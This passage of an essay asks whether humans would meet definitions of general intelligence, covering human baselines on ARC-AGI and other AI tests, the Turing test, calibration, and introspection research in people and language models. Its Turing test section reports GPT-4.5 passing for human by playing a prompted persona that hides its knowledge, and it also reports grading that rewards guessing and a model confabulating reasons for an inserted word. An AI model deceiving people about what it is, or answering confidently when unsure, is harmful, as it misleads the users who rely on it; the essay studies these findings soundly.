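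Another of Majumdar's requirements suggests how an agent could assess itself. An AGI must attach a confidence to each task, and its confidence must match how often it succeeds, within a small tolerance. If such an agent's average confidence over randomly chosen tasks is 97%, its overall success rate must be about 97%. The agent couldn't tell from its confidence alone that the confidence was accurate, but it could compare its predictions with its results.

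Majumdar argues separately that no finite number of tests could settle the matter for every possible distribution of tasks. He compares a distribution on which the agent never fails with one where a task it can't do has a probability slightly above the permitted failure rate. According to his proof, any examiner trying to tell which distribution the tasks came from would have a worst-case error rate of at least 50%.

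This is wrong for the pair of distributions he uses. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 5% and the impossible task has 6% of the weight. An examiner who drew 100 tasks at random would see the impossible one at least once 99.8% of the time, so watching for it would nearly always give the right answer. Borderline cases are hard to test, such as whether a failure rate is 4.999% or 5.001%, but nobody's view of human intelligence depends on a difference that small.

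### Estimating how many gaps remain

People can recognise general intelligence in themselves if "general" means having a wide range, and neither Gödel's theorems nor Majumdar's proofs rule this out. The evidence is public, since it is what people have learned and how this compares with what other animals and machines can learn. People can't establish in the same way that their range is complete, because one new task could always prove them wrong. But they could do much more to estimate how large the gaps are.

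If a mind failed at 1% of tasks, it would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 random ones without a failure. A perfect result on 300 random tasks would therefore be good evidence that its failure rate was below 1%. But a random sample is hard to get, since people can list only the tasks they think of. A fairer sample would have to come from a source that doesn't depend on human imagination, such as randomly generated programs or the behaviour of other species.

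Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing what fraction of the next catch is marked. The same method could estimate how many human failures remain undiscovered. Suppose zoologists list 40 tasks that animals can do and unaided people can't, and AI researchers, working separately with machines, list 30 tasks that machines can do and unaided people can't. If ten tasks appear on both lists, the AI researchers have found a quarter of the zoologists' 40. If they have also found a quarter of all human failures, the total is about 120. The two groups have found 60 between them, so about 60 remain.

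The estimate assumes that the two groups search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Two groups of humans would probably notice the same kinds of failure, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. The estimate would be more reliable if one list came from machines that chose their own questions, but it would still leave out any failure that neither people nor machines could detect.

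## How people score on tests written for artificial intelligence

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tried a small version of the experiment that Legg and Hutter had suggested. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), they gave people and a simple learning program the same randomly generated tasks. The program did about as well as the people.

### A test meant for any agent

Each task took place on a board of three to nine connected squares. The player moved from square to square, as did two other figures, Good and Evil, which each repeated a fixed sequence of moves. Good left rewards on the squares it visited and Evil left penalties, but the player had to find out which figure was which. The researchers used neutral symbols for both, since a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given people a hint. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and random moves would average 0.

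Twenty PhD students, researchers and lecturers took the test, which had seven tasks and 350 moves in total. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. The difference could easily be chance, because the scores varied enough to be consistent with people being anywhere from about 0.05 better to about 0.09 worse.

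The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on similar tasks beforehand, which gave it some help. They wrote that they "do not consider Q-learning very intelligent" and that the test was probably not general enough. They blamed the preference for simple environments, which left little room for rich interaction. Good and Evil, for example, never reacted to anything the player did.

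This criticism of the test is plausible, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also doubted the test because it failed to rank humans above Q-learning, even though they had designed it not to take humans as the standard. Checking a new measure against a strong prior belief isn't unreasonable, since early thermometers had to roughly match people's sense of hot and cold before anyone trusted them. But a test that is accepted only if it ranks humans near the top can't provide independent evidence that humans are general.

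### Whether an educated adult would score 100%

Hendrycks and colleagues start from tests that psychologists wrote for people. Their battery covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
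| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The summary of results has no row for a person. Hendrycks and colleagues set the human score at 100% by definition, without measuring it, and many educated adults would probably fall short. A hospital nurse, for example, could easily miss all three of the following questions. One is about the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and another is about the role of Iran's Guardian Council. In the third, a sample mathematics question, three whole numbers *a*, 720 and *b* increase by the same ratio each time, and the test-taker must find the sum of the digits of the smallest possible *b*. (The numbers are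 675, 720 and 768, so the answer is 21.)

Few people would succeed on every part of the battery, just as few would reach all ten of the medians of Burnell and colleagues. The battery has 47 separately scored parts, and someone with an independent 95% chance of full marks on each would average about 95% but get a perfect total only 9% of the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They define AGI by the standard of a "well-educated adult", but they acknowledge as a limitation that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything in the battery, and that a college degree is not enough to reach it. That is a much higher standard than their definition suggests.

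A total below 100% is also weak evidence of what kind of mind produced it. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories is more serious, because a system that can't retain what it learns has to start again in every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. These separate scores are more informative than the total for people as well.

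### Puzzles that a panel solves and a person often doesn't

Human scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are better documented, because hundreds of people have attempted them under controlled conditions. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles for the second version of the ARC-AGI test on 407 people, who typically spent a little over two minutes on each grid. People succeeded 62%, 66% or 75% of the time, depending on which puzzles and attempts the researchers count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an average human score of 60%.

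But people can also be said to score 100%, because every puzzle in the final test has been solved by someone. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had an average of nine or ten people try each puzzle, and kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved within two attempts. It did not require any one person to be able to solve them all.

The rule also lets in some puzzles that most people can't solve. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, there is a 62% chance that at least two will succeed, which is enough for the puzzle to qualify. A panel can therefore score 100% on a test even when its typical member scores little more than 50%.

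Pooling raises machines' scores too. In the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, the best program solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues report that 49% were solved by at least one program. Because a panel's score is a group result, a fair comparison with a single model would use the average person's score, or pool the models too.

The choice of human baseline began to matter as models improved. In May 2025 the leading models scored 3% or less on ARC-AGI-2, below any human baseline. Models have since passed the average tester. A model that scored 80% would be well above the average tester and well below the panel, so a journalist could truthfully report that it scored above humans or below them.

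On the original ARC-AGI, two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, so at least some individuals could solve nearly all of them. The second version is harder for people as well as machines, which is partly why its individual and pooled baselines are so far apart.

### Games without instructions

The third version replaced the puzzles with simple games on a grid of coloured squares. Players aren't told the goal or the rules and have to discover both by trying things. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, and a game could stay in the test only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The final test has 135 games, and humans can solve 100% of them in the same pooled sense as before.

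ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Players finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another. In 15 of the 25 games, most players did not finish every level. Each tester got through about nine games in a session, so the 100% figure describes what a large group achieved together.

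The official score also depends on how many moves a player needs. For each completed level, it is

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's moves)²

The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves, counting only people who completed it. If the baseline is ten moves, someone who takes ten scores 100%, someone who takes twenty scores 25%, and someone who takes a hundred scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, the maximum is 115%, and later levels count for more.

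Each level's baseline counts only people who finished it, so 100% corresponds to a typical successful player. A typical player scores considerably lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low estimate of human scores, but the figure is believable given how many attempts ended before the last level.

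ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. It switched to the median because one lucky run could set a standard that ordinary good play wouldn't reach. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

### Which people the baseline describes

*VISTA* (2026), a paper about AI systems that reason about images and games, describes two tests that use other human baselines. For a set of games called AI GameStore, researchers recruited 106 people online and set the median player's score at 100. For a test of visual perception called BabyVision, 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 388 questions. They got 95.0% of the maze questions and 89.5% of the line-tracing questions right.

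| Test | Who the human baseline is | What a typical person scores |
|---|---|---|
| AI GameStore | The median player | 100, by definition |
| BabyVision (mazes) | The average of 16 graduates | Unknown for people without degrees |
| ARC-AGI-2 | A panel, with at least two solvers per puzzle | About 60% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The median player who completed each level | About 48% on the public games |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | An idealised, highly proficient adult | Unknown |

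"Human level" means something different in each row. A system at human level on AI GameStore has matched the median player, whereas a system that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 has done what few individual testers could.

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and judged that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support many claims about superhuman performance. They published a checklist for researchers that covers, for example, whom to recruit, how many people to test and whether people and models get the same questions.

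ARC Prize does better than most by these standards, since it has published its procedure and hundreds of full game records, but its panels are small. If five of ten people finish a game, the true share of people who could finish it might be from about 19% to 81%. Ten people are enough to show that humans can finish a game, but too few to estimate how many can. The testers were also paid volunteers from one American city, so they don't represent people in general.

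### Performance and competence

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of the leading models it tested scored 0.50%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. The main difference between the two was the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what the model can remember between moves.

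| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write for itself | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with summaries when the record gets too long | 99.9% |

With the Provider Adapter and the model's maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

In 2020 the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied a distinction from linguistics to comparisons between people and machines. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Firestone argued that a fair comparison has to consider the limits each works under, and that researchers can sometimes equalise these by giving machines human limits or giving people the machine's.

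Memory was such a limit for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the test harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. A person tested this way would have a list of recent moves and a few brief notes, but no memory of the plan behind them. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarized the oldest part of the record instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, so the low score was partly a result of the test conditions.

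People at the testing centre kept their memories between moves, so in this respect the Provider Adapter treats a model more like a person. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because every company's model gets the same simple interface, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 62.7% is the number to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do when it remembers its own thinking.

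A harness can raise a model's score by adding competence that the model lacked. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes a harness built by researchers who had seen a few of the games. It raised the score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another. Much of the competence probably came from the researchers. Keeping a model's own reasoning is much easier to defend than adding hand-written strategies, because it adds no information about the game.

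Human scores also measure performance, and may understate what people can do. Testers received $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, so they could sometimes earn more by leaving a hard game for an easier one. Even after the researchers excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had twenty minutes before anyone asked them to stop. With more time, or a second attempt, many of these people might have succeeded. The 42% completion rate measures how often testers finished a new game under those conditions, and the share who could learn to finish it is probably higher.

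The comparison also depends on what is counted. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves but not computation, so a model can compute for any length of time before each move without losing points. By that measure, Astra beats the typical successful player. People still do better on cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

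Astra's score on either harness is higher than the average tester's estimated 48%, although that estimate comes from the easier public games. Astra has probably outperformed the average person on this test, and with the Provider Adapter it has matched the successful testers. ARC Prize still says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Similarly, a person who finished all 135 games would have shown an impressive ability to learn games of this kind, but that would be much weaker evidence of what else they could do.

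### When people lose the Turing test

In the Turing test, a person can be mistaken for the machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. The participants, 126 students and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games that the researchers could analyse.

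GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, did best when its instructions told it to play a quiet 19-year-old who liked video games and used slang. Interrogators who had to decide whether it or a real person was the human then chose the model 73% of the time and the person only 27% of the time.

| The person's opponent | Machine chosen as human | Real person chosen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the character | 73% | 27% |
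| GPT-4.5 without the character | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |

The people in these games came from the same two groups throughout, but their success rate ranged from 27% to 77% because their opponents changed, so such a score can't measure a person's own intelligence. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by having interrogators judge one partner at a time. Even without a rival in the same game, interrogators judged real people to be human only 67% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4.

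The interrogators mostly weren't testing intelligence. In 61% of the 2025 games they made small talk, and in only 12% did they ask about knowledge or reasoning. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who noticed that a partner didn't know something an AI would know. GPT-4.5 was accordingly instructed to play a character who didn't show wide knowledge. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and does not directly measure intelligence.

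The two results for GPT-4.5 also illustrate Firestone's distinction, because changing the instructions doubled the same model's score. Jones and Bergen argue that how easily a model can adopt a character is part of its ability. This seems right for the ability to imitate people, but adopting a character easily is weak evidence of general intelligence, because a person who couldn't pretend to be someone else might be just as capable in every other way.

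### One person and most of the economy

OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Nobody has turned this into a standard test that a person could take, but we can estimate how one person would do under different readings of "humans".

No one meets the standard of matching the best worker in every occupation. The US government's classification has 867 detailed occupations, and someone who became the best in the world at five of them would cover 0.6% of the list. Those five would account for a different share of economic value, but still far less than half.

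Matching the typical worker in each occupation is an easier standard, but an experienced nurse would still do worse than the typical electrician, accountant, pilot and translator at those jobs.

The result changes if we compare the nurse with a typical adult who has no special training. At jobs neither has learned, the nurse would do better about half the time, and she would win easily at nursing. Someone slightly above average at most things could therefore pass. But a machine only a little better than an untrained adult at surgery or accounting would have almost no economic value, so OpenAI can hardly mean this comparison.

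Humans fail OpenAI's definition even when their abilities are pooled, though pooling makes them look most capable on the ARC-AGI tests. All people together can do all the work that people do, but the definition requires a system to *outperform* humans, and together they can only equal their own performance. A machine could meet the definition, but a person or group could meet it only if compared with less capable people.

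## Whether self-reflection and awareness are part of general intelligence

ARC-AGI, the Turing test and OpenAI's definition are all based on what a person or machine does, and none directly requires self-knowledge. Some definitions of AGI do. For example, the one in the book that made the term common required a degree of self-understanding.

Self-understanding can mean several things. Suppose a nurse works out a drug dose at the end of a night shift. She doubts her answer and checks it, which is metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. She knows that she is tired without looking in a mirror, which is introspection, or learning about one's own mental states from the inside. She also knows, perhaps from a colleague, that she makes more arithmetic mistakes at night. This is part of her model of herself, her beliefs about her own abilities and habits, whatever their source.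 Finally, being tired feels like something to her, which is conscious experience.

Some forms of self-reflection and awareness can occur without others. A spam filter that passes doubtful messages to a person monitors its own decisions, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. A newborn baby probably feels pain but has few beliefs, if any, about its own abilities.

### What the definitions ask for

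| Source | Metacognition | A model of oneself | Conscious experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Required | Required, as awareness of one's limits | Not required |
| Burnell and colleagues | One of ten faculties | Part of metacognition | Not on the list |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Not in the definition | Not in the definition | Set aside as untestable |

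None of the four names introspection as a separate requirement.

Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality, but they use the term broadly, to cover learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and understanding what other people think. Burnell and colleagues divide these among learning, metacognition and social cognition. So part of what Morris and colleagues require as metacognition is the ability to learn. They also leave open whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks to count as general, which is odd if these abilities are prerequisites.

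Burnell and colleagues split metacognition into knowledge, monitoring and control. Knowledge includes knowing what one remembers and what one is bad at. Monitoring includes noticing errors, estimating the chance that an answer is right, and remembering where information came from. Control means acting on both, for example by no longer studying a topic one already knows well. They found that good tests of metacognition are scarce, and in March 2026 they announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to get more built.

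They say that they judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how it does so. One item in their framework, the generation of internal thoughts, fits this rule poorly. They list it under the ability to produce outputs and call conscious thought "critical for human problem solving," but concede that a system's thoughts may be impossible to evaluate.

Avoiding hallucination is the closest item to metacognition on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. A system that could detect gaps in its knowledge would hallucinate less, but nothing on the list covers recognizing when to ask for help. This may be because they started with psychological tests, which mostly score people's answers and not their confidence in them.

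*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) sets a more demanding standard. To reach the paper's highest level, an AGI must show "a coherent, integrated sense of self-agency" across many new and complex tasks. Even this definition leaves open whether such a system would have conscious experience.

### Why an agent has to notice when it is failing

The best argument for including metacognition concerns what it allows an agent to do. It can be put in five steps:

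1. Nobody can prepare an agent in advance for every task, so a general agent will meet tasks that are new to it.
2. It will get some of these wrong at first.
3. To do better it must change its approach, learn something or ask for help.
4. It can do this at the right moment only if it can tell that its present approach is failing.
5. Often nobody else will tell it, or not until it is too late.

Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn because of the first step. They also think an AI can work well as a collaborator or an independent agent only if it knows when to consult a person.

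An agent that can spot its own likely mistakes can make much better use of help. Suppose two agents each solve 80 of 100 new problems, and each may pass 20 problems to an expert who always gets them right. One agent has no idea which of its answers are wrong, so it picks 20 at random. On average, four of these are wrong, and it finishes with 84 correct answers. The other agent picks 20 answers it doubts, and 15 of them are wrong, so it finishes with 95. A test of unaided problem-solving would give both agents the same score.

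The difference grows in long tasks, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin everything that follows. An agent that makes such a mistake on 2% of steps, and corrects none of them, will complete a 50-step task only 36% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten of these mistakes, it will succeed 90% of the time.

However, metacognition is not strictly necessary for solving new problems. Natural selection has solved many without it, but it did so through the deaths of most unsuccessful organisms. An agent can also learn of its mistakes from its surroundings, as a programmer does when a program fails to run. The argument therefore applies mainly to tasks where mistakes do serious harm and feedback is slow or missing. Much ordinary human work, such as medicine, is of this kind, so a system without metacognition would handle a narrower range of tasks than people do.

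### Whether intelligence needs experience

This argument doesn't require the agent to feel anything. Morris and colleagues exclude consciousness from their criteria because they want to define AGI by capabilities rather than the processes behind them. They add that scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise leave subjective experience out of their discussion because it offers "no falsifiable test for engineering progress".

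The best-known argument that capabilities are not enough comes from Searle. He imagined himself locked in a room, exchanging written messages in Chinese with people outside by following a program's rules, though he did not understand the language. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

Many people reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even if the person inside it doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors, and still not know what any of the characters meant. Feser makes the same point by comparing AI to stage magic, arguing that a machine without understanding can only imitate intelligence.

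Chen and colleagues hold that a system has a model of the world if it can say what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan pointed out in a comment on Daily Nous that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument, which they don't address. The person in the room could answer such questions too.

Searle also observed that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulation of someone doing sums produces real answers, because imitating addition accurately is adding. The two sides disagree about whether intelligence is more like a storm or more like addition. If general intelligence is the ability to handle or learn a wide range of tasks, it is like addition, and Searle's room has a good deal of it, at least for answering written questions. Anyone who uses "intelligence" to mean understanding or experience can deny that the room has it, but they are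 talking about a different property.

Subjective experience may well matter more. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) notes that it is the kind of consciousness people most often consider relevant to moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for their own sake. This is a reason to study consciousness in machines, but it doesn't make consciousness part of general intelligence.

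Requiring experience would add nothing to a good test of range. If experience helps an agent do new tasks, the benefit will appear in how well it does them, and if it makes no difference to what the agent can do, it can't affect the agent's range. This is a stronger reason to leave experience out than the fact that nobody can test for it, since something untestable could still be essential. Morris and colleagues also allow that research into the inner workings of models may one day provide measures of process.

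"Awareness" can also mean what philosophers call access consciousness, and this does affect range. Information is conscious in this sense when it is available for reasoning, speech and deliberate decisions. Philosophers distinguish this from phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself. Blindsight illustrates the difference. Patients with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet when researchers ask them to guess, many can point to an object there far more accurately than chance. But they rarely use this information without prompting. A thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Information that an agent can't access in this sense is of little use to it in a new situation, and researchers can test for access by watching what the agent does.

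### How well people know why they chose

If accurate self-report is a criterion for machines, it should apply to people too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know what caused their own behaviour.

In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

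In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Some of the pairs were meant to suggest a particular answer. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the hints raised the share of students who gave the suggested answer from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

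Nisbett and Wilson also asked people who had only read a description of an experiment to guess what would influence someone in that situation. Their guesses were much like the participants' own explanations. This suggests that the participants, too, were drawing on common-sense theories about behaviour rather than introspecting.

The experiments are somewhat unfair to the people in them, because each shopper made just one choice and the effect of position shows up only across many shoppers' choices. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report what they are thinking about, and doubted only that people can observe the processes behind it. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended the first kind of report. They argued that people who think aloud during a task can describe fairly accurately what has their attention, such as the numbers they are carrying in a sum.

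Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more surprising failure in 2005. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons behind the choice. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

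The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including every swap they later claimed to have suspected, the total was no more than 26%. In the remaining cases, people explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none. Explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in how detailed, emotional or certain they were.

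Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they would notice if someone swapped the photographs in an experiment like this. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would, so they were wrong about their ability to detect a change to their own choices.

The experiment, called choice blindness, doesn't show that people have no access to their reasons. The choices were trivial, and participants may have looked at the photograph in front of them to find something to say. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but before revealing the photograph, an interviewer helped some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. These participants detected 80% of the swaps. People therefore seem able to learn more about their decisions than they usually do, though these participants needed expert help.

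### Injecting thoughts into a language model

It is harder to test whether a language model can introspect, because models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, and can produce similar descriptions whether or not they have any access to their internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports experiments that avoid this problem by changing the model's internal state and checking whether its answers change to match.

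The method, called concept injection, works on the model's activations, the numbers that it calculates while it processes text. For the concept of capital letters, it goes as follows:

1. The researchers give the model a text in capitals and record its activations.
2. They do the same with an ordinary text and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference represents capital letters.
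3. They tell the model that someone may inject a "thought" into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
4. While the model answers, they add the recorded difference to its activations. In control trials they add nothing.

In one successful trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It reported that something was unusual before it mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection by reading its own answer.

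Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best injection strength and the best place in the network. The model did not detect weak injections, and it became confused when they were too strong. After an injection of "dust", for example, it described a tiny speck as though it could see one. But the production models made no false reports in 100 control trials.

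Given these numbers, a positive report is much more informative than a denial. Suppose that half of all trials include an injection. 100 control trials without an error are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even at that rate, a report of an injected thought would be true at least 87% of the time. If the model denied noticing anything in every injection trial it failed, a denial would be true only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

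The researchers counted a self-report as introspection only if it met four conditions. It must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This influence must not pass through anything the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent that it is in that state, and not just produce a word that the injection made more likely. The researchers had only indirect evidence for the last condition.

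Many human self-reports would fail the same conditions. The shoppers' explanations were inaccurate, and Nisbett and Wilson's students gave reasons that an outsider could have guessed. The comparison has limits because the model had to detect a state, while the shoppers had to explain a choice, which is probably harder. Nobody has tested whether people could detect a concept that an experimenter had inserted into their brains.

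Another of the experiments is closer to choice blindness. The researchers asked the model what came to mind when it read a sentence about a crooked painting, and put "bread" into its answer. When they asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually apologised and called it an accident. So unlike most of Johansson's participants, it rejected a choice it hadn't made. However, "bread" was much more obviously out of place than a swapped face.

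The researchers then repeated the test after injecting the concept of bread into the activations that came before the answer. This time the model accepted the word as its own and, according to Anthropic, explained it with a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the change suggests that the model had been checking the word against a record of what it intended to say. The model had some access to whether it had intended the word, but its explanation was as much an invention as the remark about the earrings.

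The researchers also tested whether models can control their internal states. They asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while *not* thinking about them. Activations for aquariums were above their normal level in both cases, but were stronger when the model was told to think about aquariums. Anthropic compares this to how hard people find it not to think of a polar bear when told not to.

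Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with large open-source models, which often detected that something was wrong but could not identify what it was. When they guessed, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. They also needed less text to report an injection than to name the right concept. These results fit a simple mechanism that Anthropic had suggested, an internal alarm that responds to any unusual pattern of activity. Such an alarm would be useful, but it would no more be a sign of awareness than a warning light on a car's dashboard is.

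The injection experiments are good evidence that some models have limited access to their own internal states. The 20% figure describes models from 2025, and the most capable ones tested did best, so later models may do better. The results also depend partly on how a model was trained to behave. Some older models tended to refuse the task, and versions trained not to refuse requests performed better, so a low score did not always mean the ability was missing. The experiments don't show whether a model has experiences. Anthropic writes that the results could suggest a rudimentary form of access consciousness, though even this is unclear, and that they don't directly address phenomenal consciousness.

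### Whether confidence matches success

For the functional argument, it matters more whether an agent knows when its answers are likely to be wrong than whether it can detect an injected thought. A commenter on Daily Nous argued that people and language models differ in this respect. According to the commenter, a philosophy professor asked specific questions could say roughly where her answers might fall short, and her errors would probably occur there, but with a language model "this is completely unpredictable."

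Researchers measure self-reflection with calibration, the match between confidence and success that Majumdar requires of an AGI. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because an agent also has to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. An agent that gets 80% of answers right and claims 80% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check.

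The commenter's claim is too strong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question before attempting it. This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where the predictions were less well calibrated. That is a serious limitation for the functional argument, which is about unfamiliar tasks.

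Later training can also damage calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that before it trained GPT-4 to be a helpful assistant, the model's confidence on one set of exam questions differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. It found an average difference of about seven points after that training.

In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, blamed part of the problem on how researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. They proposed deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model that is 80% sure should answer, because it would gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. A model that is only 60% sure would lose 0.6 points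 on average, so it should answer "I don't know".

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on a test of factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By the usual measure, o4-mini is slightly better. But the other model gave about a third as many wrong answers, which would make it much more useful to anyone who couldn't check its answers.

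People are also far from perfectly calibrated. In a 1960 study by Joe and Pauline Adams, people who were completely certain how to spell a word were right only about 80% of the time. Practice with quick feedback improves calibration. American weather forecasters, who learn every day whether they were right, have long been very well calibrated about rain. When they give a 30% chance, it rains on roughly 30% of those days.

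Good calibration is evidence of metacognition, but it doesn't require introspection. A model might be less confident about an obscure medieval bishop because it has learned that questions about obscure people are hard. Someone else who knew the model's record could also predict that it was more likely to get such questions wrong. Similarly, a nurse who checks her arithmetic because a colleague warned her about night shifts catches her mistake without introspecting.

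### A criterion that people could meet

A definition of general intelligence that required agents to explain accurately why they made their choices would exclude most people, at least for choices like those in the experiments. More people would meet a requirement to report their current thoughts accurately, since people can usually say what they are thinking about. But that requirement would be hard to apply fairly to humans, because researchers can rarely check a person's report against a known internal state, as they can with a model.

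A weaker criterion is enough for the functional argument. An agent should notice enough of its own failures on unfamiliar tasks to correct them, ask for help or stop. It can notice them by any means, such as introspecting, adding up a column of figures twice, or remembering what it usually gets wrong. It doesn't have to be conscious, and it doesn't have to notice every failure, which no agent with blind spots could do.

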